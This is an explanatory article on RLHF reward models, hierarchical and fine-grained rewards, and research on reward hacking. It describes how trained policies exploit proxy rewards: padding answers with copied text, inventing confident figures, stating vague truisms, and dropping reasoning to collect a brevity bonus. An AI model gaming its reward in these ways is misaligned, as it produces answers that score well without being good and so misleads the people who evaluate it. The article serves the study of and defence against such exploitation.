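# Hierarchical reward models for RLHF, and whether finer reward signals reduce exploitation

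## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to exploit one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring answers, and the first model is then trained to write answers that score highly. The second model is called the *reward model*, and the first is called the *policy*. The reward model usually gives each answer a single *overall score*. A *hierarchical reward* relates the overall score by some rule to finer scores for single sentences, reasoning steps, or qualities such as factual accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the finer scores make it harder for a policy to gain reward without writing better answers, or give it more scores to exploit.

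### From comparisons to a score

Most later work follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They began with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and trained it to imitate answers that hired labellers had written. The resulting model then generated several answers to each prompt, and labellers from a team of about 40 ranked between four and nine of these at a time. A ranking of nine answers could yield 36 pairwise comparisons.

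To turn comparisons into a score, the team took a copy of the model, removed the final layer that predicts the next word, and trained it to output a single number instead. The training rule rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

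Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives a 73% predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31; if it scores it 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

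Since the formula uses only differences between scores, adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, and a score of 3 means little by itself. This becomes a problem when adding the score to another one on a different scale. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time (the match with the figure above is a coincidence).

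### Training the policy

In the last stage the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person takes part in this loop. Left alone, it can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, into text unlike anything the labellers compared, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for distance:

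$$\text{reward} = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the answer's probability under the current policy, $\pi$, divided by its probability under the starting model. If the policy has made an answer ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.3, and if $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence*, the standard measure of how far a policy has moved from the starting model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated), this penalty is still the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026.

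Three ways of optimising against a score are common. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the InstructGPT work, trains a second network to predict the remaining reward at each token (a word or piece of a word). PPO makes tokens more likely when they lead to more reward than predicted, and it clips each update so that no single batch changes the policy much.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does not use the second network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares their rewards. In the version given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and so do rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0. In *Scaling Laws for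 Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) worked out that this division had cancelled a bonus for consistency that they had added to one of their training runs.

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Researchers like it because it is simple and because its KL divergence from the starting model has a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

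### When the score and the quality part ways

A reward model is a stand-in for what developers want from an answer, which nobody can write down as a function. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and the stand-in the proxy gap. *Exploitation*, or reward hacking, happens when training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly but whose true value is not high. To observe it, an experimenter needs both the *proxy score*, which training optimises, and a *reference score* from a more trusted source that training never uses. If the proxy score climbs while the reference score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the reward.

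Definitions differ on whether a policy is exploiting the reward model if its score rises while the true reward stalls. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition that requires the true reward to fall, whereas Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also count a plateau. The wider definition is more practical here, since a policy that raises its score without improving the true reward has found a flaw in the reward model, even if it has done no harm yet.

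Exploitation differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. According to Lambert, a policy that exploits its reward gets better at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but that measure was never quite right. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that raise the score because of an accident in the reward model's training.

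The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the results with the gold model. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. These models are small and old, but the pattern has held up.

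With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and found that it held up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and so a later, higher peak. More comparison data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

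Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy reaching answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. Under their assumptions about the noise, random error in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but never make it fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus random noise, picking high-scoring answers would partly mean picking those whose scores the noise had raised. If the gold score and the noise varied equally, each point of proxy gain would bring half a point of gold gain.

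In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, although the authors warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger limitation is that the gold model supplied the labels, so the experiments could not capture any difference between what human labellers choose and what people want.

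Later work has confirmed the rise and fall but changed some details. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues linked the safe distance to the amount of comparison data. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Squaring the number of comparisons therefore raises the limit set by the data by a factor of only about 1.4. Their results with a 70-billion-parameter reference model closely fit this dependence on data, but they tested it by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, without training a policy.

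Raychev and colleagues replaced the scoring model with a *judge*, a language model that reads two stories and picks the better one. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the reference on a fixed set of pairs, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, training with them produced worse policies than training with judges that answered at once. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward in training. The reference score is also somewhat suspect, because it came from another judge. In one of the settings where the judges that answered at once did better, 94% of the winning policy's stories opened with the same line, and a different judge preferred that policy's stories in only 17 of 40 pairs.

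### Two meanings of "finer"

*Granularity* is how small a part of a response, or how narrow an aspect of it, receives its own score. Papers use "fine-grained" for both. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the answer has three sentences: a correct time, a false explanation, and a wish for a pleasant meal. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer one score.

Scoring by part would give each sentence its own number, perhaps +1, −1 and 0. Wu (2025) uses "reward granularity" in this sense in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods. An *outcome reward* scores the finished result, and a *process reward* scores each step. Scoring by aspect gives the whole answer several scores, such as one each for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mean this by fine-grained scores in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling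 Are Complementary*, as do the designers of rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for a particular prompt.

A reward model can score an answer by part, which shows where a fault is, or by aspect, which shows what kind of fault it is. A design can do both, as when annotators mark each error and its type. The extra scores are called *sub-scores*, or components. The information needed for them has often been collected already. For example, Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers record whether an answer made things up, ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice, but used only the rankings in the reward model's loss.

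### Putting the scores back together

The algorithms above need one number for each thing they score, so any design with several scores needs an *aggregation* rule. The plainest is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k$$

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An answer that scores 0.2, 1 and 1 gets 0.60, while a more accurate answer that scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 gets only 0.58. The first answer's completeness and clarity make up for its poor accuracy. This effect is called *compensation*, and every weighted sum with positive weights allows it to some degree. That includes the average, which weights all scores equally and is used in one version of Zhang and colleagues' model. For combining the scores of a solution's steps, Lambert lists the minimum as an alternative to the mean and the weighted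 sum. Applied to the two answers here, the minimum would rank the second higher, by 0.4 to 0.2, but it ignores everything except the worst score.

In a weighted sum, all the components are on one level. A reward is hierarchical when some scores control others, usually through one of three rules. A threshold rule counts some scores only when another is high enough, so an answer might earn points for style only if its overall score passes the threshold. A division rule splits the overall score among sentences or tokens. A grouping rule sorts the components into sets, such as essential and optional criteria, and treats the sets differently.

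Wang and colleagues argue that combining many human criteria into a single number leaves blind spots where the score stays high as quality drops. Zhang and colleagues also argue for finer scores, saying that it is harder for a policy to produce a poor answer that still scores well when it must do well on several attributes at once.

The argument against finer reward signals is that each sub-score is also a proxy with its own errors, and a policy can gain by finding the one that is easiest to satisfy. Lambert warns that making a reward function more specific carries a strong risk of instability, and that reinforcement learning is good at exploiting a reward that rises smoothly as the policy changes.

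## What changed when annotators marked each error instead of ranking whole answers?

Much of the work on finer rewards in RLHF goes back to an experiment by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They had annotators mark the errors in each answer, trained one reward model per type of error, and then trained a policy on all of these rewards. For comparison, they trained another policy in the ordinary way, on the same annotators' preferences between whole answers. The policy was T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters and is very small by current standards, so the scores are out of date. The design is still in use, and the lesson of an ablation that removed the reward models one at a time still applies.

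### Marking the errors

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions using supplied Wikipedia passages. One question asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two people held the office. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large to imitate 1,000 human-written answers, then sampled one answer from it for each of the remaining 2,853 training questions. Fifteen workers who had passed a qualifying test compared these answers with the passages and marked two types of error. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text first, and then, in the remaining text, facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted missing information and wrote a corrected answer.

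When two workers reviewed the same 300 answers, they seldom marked exactly the same words. But they agreed in 83% of cases on whether a sub-sentence (a piece between commas or semicolons) contained a relevance error, in 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and in 85% on whether the answer was complete. The team therefore scored relevance by sub-sentence, factuality by sentence, and completeness by whole answer. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers in pairs.

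### Are narrow judgements more reliable?

Someone comparing two long answers with different faults has to decide how much each fault matters. Checking one sentence against a passage doesn't require this, so Wu and colleagues expected narrow judgements to be more consistent and easier for a reward model to learn. On held-out answers, their relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly and their factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. The overall preference model matched the annotators' choice in only 57.2% of pairs.

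These figures are less comparable than they look. In the training data, 52% of the sub-sentences and 68% of the sentences had no error, so a model that always answered "no error" would have scored roughly that much. The factuality model therefore beats that baseline by about ten points. The completeness model also had an easier target. The team computed its training pairs by comparing the passage sentences each answer drew on with those behind the corrected answer, so the labels have none of the inconsistency of human preferences.

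Later evidence supports the argument for judging facts, but not for judging relevance. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, had annotators judge the faithfulness of long summaries clause by clause, which cut the standard deviation between their scores from 18.5 to 6.8. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, asked six physicians to judge 300 answers to patients' questions, either whole or one sentence at a time. Judging by sentence raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32. Their explanation is that a physician can check a factual claim by itself, while relevance depends on the rest of the answer. If that is right, Wu and colleagues used their finest granularity for relevance, the quality least suited to it. When they inspected their relevance model's mistakes,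 nearly all involved background information that only some readers would find useful.

Annotators can also agree and be wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that factual errors had little effect on people's overall ratings, which is a good reason to ask about facts separately. But when crowdworkers were asked only about errors, they still missed more factual errors in assertive text, compared with the researchers' own careful labels. A factuality score learned from such labels would reward a policy for sounding assertive.

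Language-model judges show the opposite of the pattern Wu and colleagues expected in people. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 medical answers. The selected judge's correlation with that verdict was 0.85 for overall preference, 0.70 for factual correctness and 0.53 for whether a sentence was necessary.

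Marked spans can be useful even when annotators disagree about them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people highlight what they liked and disliked in answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. Annotators agreed moderately on which of two answers was better, but hardly at all on exact spans. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one by one, and the team trained it to prefer each version to the one before. In human evaluations, the resulting model had an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 after training on ordinary comparisons. Highlighting added only 9% to annotation time. The method used no reward model, so the gain may come more from the rewriting than from finer scores.

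Finer labels can also leave out something that people care about. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) predicted people's ratings of generated images better from overall ratings alone than from separate attributes such as brightness and distortion. This may be partly because another model had supplied the attribute labels. The finer labels did help in a synthetic test where the researchers knew exactly which attributes mattered.

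### Where each reward lands

An ordinary RLHF reward arrives at the last token of the answer, and PPO has to work out which earlier tokens deserve the credit. Wu and colleagues placed each score at the end of the segment it described, much as process rewards do in mathematics. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

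$k$ indexes the reward models and $j$ the segments each model scores. $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in a segment, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The final term is the KL penalty, applied to each token $a_t$ given the text before it, $s_t$. Most tokens therefore receive only the penalty, while the last token of a segment also receives that segment's score times the weight $w_k$. The relevance and factuality models output +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". The completeness model outputs one number for the whole answer. The main weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

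The earlier answer about cooked rice gives a correct storage time, a false explanation and a wish for a pleasant meal. If each sentence counts as one sub-sentence and we ignore the KL penalty, the storage time receives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 because it is relevant and correct. The explanation is relevant but false, so it receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The wish is irrelevant but contains no false claim, so it receives −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. The last token also receives 0.3 times the completeness score.

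The wish slightly raises the answer's total reward. Scores add up along the answer, so each further sentence without a factual error adds another 0.5, and the relevance model is the main penalty on padding. If a comma split the wish into two irrelevant sub-sentences, it would lower the total by 0.1 instead.

### Does the placement alone help?

Wu and colleagues tested the timing of the reward separately, on a task with only one kind of score. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, rated the results from 0 to 1. One policy received 1 minus the rating of the finished text. After each sentence, the other received the rating before that sentence minus the rating after it. If the rating went from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 0.3, the two sentences earned −0.3 and +0.1. These differences always sum to the first rating minus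 the last, so both policies were rewarded for a low final rating and differed only in when the reward came.

For each prompt, the team took the highest toxicity rating among four continuations, then averaged these ratings over the prompts. The average fell from 0.192 for the starting model to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. Perplexity, a rough inverse measure of fluency, rose from 9.58 to 9.77 with the sentence rewards and to 11.75 with the whole-text reward.

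The toxicity figures are proxy scores, since Perspective supplied both the reward and the evaluation. The KL penalty also differed between the two runs, with a weight of 0.1 for the sentence rewards and 0.3 for the whole-text reward. The team had chosen the settings to bring fluency to a similar level, and had noticed that lower weights gave lower toxicity, so some of the gap may come from the weaker penalty. Perplexity was not part of the reward and stayed close to its starting value, so it is unlikely that the policy got better scores by producing gibberish. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so the results are only limited evidence about long answers.

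### Did the answers to questions get better?

The same group of workers judged answers to 200 test questions. They found fewer errors of both marked types in answers from the policy trained on the three reward models than in answers from the policy trained on overall preferences. The preference-trained policy's answers were more irrelevant and repetitive than those of the model it started from. The workers judged the fine-grained policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and the preference-trained policy's in 9.5%, with the rest tied.

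When the workers compared overall quality, the fine-grained policy won 30.5% of cases, lost 24.5%, and tied 45%. That is 61 wins to 49 losses, a margin that chance could easily produce. The completeness result, 39 to 19, is harder to attribute to chance. Still, the policy trained directly on overall preferences did not win the overall comparison.

The automatic results are weaker evidence, because most of them came from the reward models used in training. The factuality model rated 81.6% of the fine-grained policy's sentences free of errors, compared with 78.1% for the preference-trained policy and 74.9% for the starting model. The fine-grained policy's relevance score was 0.513, the same as the starting model's. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written answer, was the only automatic measure not used in training, and the two trained policies scored almost the same on it, at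 49.93 and 49.84. The claim that the answers improved therefore depends on the human evaluation, in which workers applied the same definitions of error that had been used to label the training data.

Later work, including a design that counts sub-scores only above a threshold, used the dataset and reward models as a test bed. It also inherited the problem of how to measure policy quality. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 policies against reward models of varying accuracy and found that moderately accurate ones gave the best policies. The paper describes its evaluators as independent, but their accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% are the same as those of the original reward models.

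### Removing one reward model at a time

The study's ablation bears most directly on exploitation. Wu and colleagues repeated the training three times, leaving out a different reward model each time, and scored the resulting policies on the development questions with all three reward models. In this table, relevance is the share of sub-sentences that passed the relevance model, and factuality the share of sentences that passed the factuality model.

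| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

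Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of its source passages. Copied text is usually accurate and likely to include what the answer needed, so it scored well on both remaining rewards. Average length rose to 179 tokens, close to the limit of 200. The share of accurate sentences fell, but the policy wrote many more sentences, and each accurate one earned +1. If sentences stayed about the same length, the total factuality reward rose by nearly half. The completeness score almost tripled while ROUGE dropped below its starting value, as happens when a policy exploits its reward.

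Without the factuality reward, answers became short and direct, but were often made up. For a question about how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012, the policy trained without this reward gave a figure of about $2 billion. According to the passage, that was the estimated cost of the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The policy trained without the relevance reward produced an answer that retold the accident and the salvage, and included the $2 billion total twice.

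Removing the completeness reward harmed the answers least. They were concise and mostly factual but lacked useful background. In the *Costa Concordia* example, the policy left out the accident and gave the sister ship's handover date instead of the correct one.

Each reward model thus had an easy shortcut to a high score, but another reward model penalized that shortcut. Padding raised the completeness score but lowered relevance, and a blunt invented answer raised relevance but lowered factuality. The same opposition appeared in the full training run, where the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose, until the two balanced. However, no run used one reward model alone, and the removal of relevance shows that two reward models can fail together when the same shortcut satisfies both.

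The balance also depended on weights that the team chose by search. With the other weights fixed, raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average test answer from 99 tokens to 75, and lowering it to 0.2 lengthened the answer to 110. The factuality score rose from 0.76 at the highest relevance weight to 0.86 at the lowest, although its own weight never changed. ROUGE was highest at the middle setting. Wu and colleagues reasonably present this as a way to suit different users, but a modest error in one weight also changes what the policy learns to write.

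### The same failure in a larger model

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found much the same problem with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Their reward could combine three components: the share of an answer's claims that a web search supported, the logarithm of the number of supported claims, and a bonus when a judge preferred the answer to one from a reference model. A stronger judge not used in training then compared each trained policy with the original model.

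Rewarding accuracy alone raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the policy won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original. Adding the reward for detail raised that share to 74.5% and the number of supported claims per answer from 30 to 38, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The policy had learned to make general statements, which are easy to get right. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

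Pairing accuracy with the judge's bonus instead raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the factual gain, at 68.1%. Chen and colleagues call the bonus relevance, but the judge was comparing whole answers for general quality, so an overall score counterbalanced the narrow ones. It did so only while the weights favoured it. With all three components in the sum, a small weight on detail gave a win rate of 51.8%, and a weight ten times larger lowered it to 45.7%.

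## How can an overall score decide when sub-scores count?

Under a threshold rule, sub-scores count only once the overall score is high enough, so they can't make up for a poor answer. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *ALaRM*, which they describe as the first hierarchical reward for RLHF. Their policies were T5-large and a small translation model, so their reported scores are out of date. Designs from 2025 and 2026 apply similar rules to larger models, usually replacing the learned overall score with a correctness test.

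### ALaRM step by step

The overall score came from UltraRM-13B, an existing reward model that the team used without further training. They first chose a sub-score to go with it. The starting policy wrote two answers to each training question, one by always taking the most likely next token and one by random sampling, and the team counted how often each candidate sub-score ranked them differently from the overall score.

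For question answering, the candidate sub-scores were answer length and the scores from Wu and colleagues' relevance, factuality and completeness models. The team kept only factuality because it conflicted with the overall score least often. For translation between Spanish and English, they kept the score from a grammar checker.

Next they rescaled the overall score so that sampled answers from the starting policy had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set a threshold. In question answering it was 0.6, which about 30% of those answers reached. With $r$ for the overall score and $s$ for the sub-score, the reward is

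$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } r \text{ is below the threshold} \\ r + \sigma(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula. It maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without it, a negative sub-score could give an answer that passes the threshold less reward than one that fails, which would reward the policy for staying below the threshold.

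Suppose answer A has an overall score of 0.4 and a sub-score of 3, while answer B has 1.0 and 0.5. In a plain sum, A wins by 3.4 to 1.5. Under the threshold rule, B wins because A gets only its overall score of 0.4, while B gets 1.0 + 0.62 = 1.62. Lai and colleagues also multiplied the overall score by a weight, which they set by trial at 5 for question answering and 3 for translation. With a weight of 5, B would win even in a plain sum, by 5.5 to 5, so the weight also limits the sub-score's influence.

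The sigmoid makes the sub-score work mostly as a bonus for passing the overall score's threshold. This is easiest to see in translation, where the team applied the sigmoid to every token. The grammar checker gave 0 to a correct token and −1 to an incorrect one, and the sigmoid turned these into 0.5 and 0.27. A faultless translation of 37 tokens therefore gains 18.5 points by passing the threshold, while correcting one grammatical error gains 0.23. Past the threshold, every extra token also adds reward, even if it is incorrect. This had little visible effect, since ALaRM's translations averaged 37.0 tokens, compared with 36.5 to 36.7 for the other policies.

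### Did the threshold improve the answers?

Lai and colleagues compared four policies for each task, using GPT-3.5 Turbo as an outside judge. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the team discarded verdicts that changed with the order. The table gives each policy's average percentage win rate against the other three, with the spread over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Question answering | Translation |
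|---|---|---|
| ALaRM | 54.1 ± 2.2 | 51.7 ± 2.1 |
| Sub-score alone | 53.4 ± 4.2 | 48.6 ± 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | 49.4 ± 5.9 | 49.2 ± 2.3 |
| Overall score alone | 43.1 ± 1.8 | 50.4 ± 1.0 |

In question answering, ALaRM clearly beat the policy trained on the overall score alone, winning 59.1% of direct comparisons. But the policy trained only on factuality did about as well as ALaRM, which won 49.2 ± 4.0% of their comparisons. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the factuality score at all. ALaRM won 54.0 ± 5.9% of comparisons with the weighted sum, which is too uncertain to show that a threshold works better than adding the scores. In translation, the four policies performed similarly.

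ALaRM may have had one advantage over training on factuality alone. For both policies, 75.2% of sentences passed the factuality model, but ALaRM's answers averaged 98 tokens rather than 117. ALaRM also had the highest average overall score of the four policies. However, it was trained to raise these scores, so they are weaker evidence than the judge's verdicts.

### Should the sub-scores agree with the overall score?

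Choosing sub-scores by how often they agree with the overall score can reject useful ones, because a sub-score that catches a fault the overall score misses will disagree with it. A sub-score that always agrees adds little information. But disagreement can also mean that the sub-score is noisy or measures something unimportant. Counting disagreements can't distinguish these cases, so someone would have to check a sample of them against a more trusted judgement.

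Lai and colleagues trained a separate ALaRM policy with each of the four candidate sub-scores for question answering. They again compared the policies by average win rate, each against the other three.

| Sub-score used | According to the overall score | According to the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality (kept) | 51.9 ± 1.7 | 54.7 ± 0.7 |
| Relevance (dropped) | 46.9 ± 0.7 | 55.4 ± 1.1 |
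| Completeness (dropped) | 49.5 ± 0.8 | 45.0 ± 1.5 |
| Length (dropped) | 51.7 ± 0.2 | 44.8 ± 1.3 |

The selection step correctly dropped completeness and length, but it also dropped relevance, even though the outside judge rated the relevance policy at least as highly as the factuality policy. The overall score ranked the relevance policy last and the length policy almost level with the best, while the outside judge ranked the length policy last. If the judge is right, the overall score overrated long answers, and a policy could exploit that.

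Lai and colleagues attribute such conflicts to biases and flaws in the overall score and treat them as outside the paper's scope, but these conflicts are the central problem for exploitation. A threshold prevents a sub-score from raising the reward for an answer that the overall score rates as poor, but a poor answer that the overall score rates highly still passes, and in ALaRM it also receives the bonus.

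### Ranking the signals instead of weighting them

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents HERON, a method that starts without an overall score. A person ranks the available signals by importance, and HERON compares two answers on the most important one first. If the answers differ on that signal by more than a set margin, the better one wins. Otherwise HERON moves to the next signal, and it discards pairs that are close on all of them. Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to one standard deviation of its signal. The resulting comparisons train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss.

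Suppose correctness comes before helpfulness and both have a margin of 1. An answer that scores 4 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness beats one that scores 2 and 4, because the gap in correctness is larger than the margin. If the second answer had scored 3 for correctness, the two would count as equal on correctness and the second would win on helpfulness.

Bukharin and colleagues argue that people find it easier to rank signals than to give them numerical weights. The signals' units don't matter, since the reward model receives only the result of each comparison. Their main evidence comes from simulated traffic lights at four junctions, with six signals such as queue length and waiting time. An automatic search for good weights could match HERON but needed 5 to 15 times as many tuning runs. HERON scored higher on a hand-designed reference reward than policies trained directly on that reward.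 It also performed better when the researchers changed the speed of the cars halfway through training. On four simulated robots, where the signals have no clear order, it did as well as a weighted sum or slightly better.

The evidence from language models is weaker. On a set of 5,000 programming problems, a small code model trained with HERON solved 1.72% on the first attempt and 10.19% when given 50 attempts, compared with 1.71% and 9.81% when trained with hand-set reward values. This experiment still involved tuning, because the team multiplied the learned reward by a factor that depended on whether the program passed its tests, and searched for the best size of that factor.

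The other language experiment trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on answers that people had rated for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, in that order of priority. Four automatic judges preferred HERON's answers to the starting model's in 64.6% of cases on average, compared with 56.1% and 57.1% for two weighted sums. But HERON used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, while the weighted sums used REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, so the difference in algorithm may explain as much of the gap as the ranking does.

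HERON's priorities are also less strict than they look. Take three answers with these ratings, and margins of 1 as before:

| Answer | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 4 |

Answer D beats C on helpfulness, E beats D on helpfulness, and C beats E on correctness. No single score can match all three results, so a reward model trained on such comparisons will get some of them wrong. More importantly, the method applies the order of priority only when labeling comparisons. During training, the policy receives just one learned score, which has its own errors, so an incorrect answer still earns a high reward if the reward model scores it as though it were correct.

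Neither paper measured exploitation, since neither tracked the trained reward against a reference score during training.

### Letting a correctness check decide

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 did make that comparison, on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, using a reward model that scored the quality of its reasoning from 0 to 1. In one version, they added this score to the reward for passing the tests. Within 50 training steps, the reasoning score neared its maximum while performance on a coding benchmark stagnated. In the version they recommend, the reasoning score counted only if the code passed every test. The score then rose slowly and the benchmark results kept improving. A softer rule, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than addition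 but worse than the strict rule.

These comparisons covered the first 500 steps. In the full training run, the strict rule raised average accuracy over several coding benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.5%, while training without a reasoning score raised it to 54.9%. The finer score therefore improved results on an independent measure when a harder test controlled it. It could also help when every answer in a GRPO group passes the test. The test rewards are then all equal and the policy learns nothing from them, but the reasoning score still separates better solutions from worse ones.

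Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. When the two rewards were added together, the policy stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. It solved 22.0% of test problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4% when trained on correctness alone. Under their alternative rule, Trust-Anchored Gating, brevity counts only for correct answers, so an incorrect answer gets 0, a correct but long one gets half the full reward, and a correct short one gets all of it. With this rule, the policy solved 58.1% of problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone.

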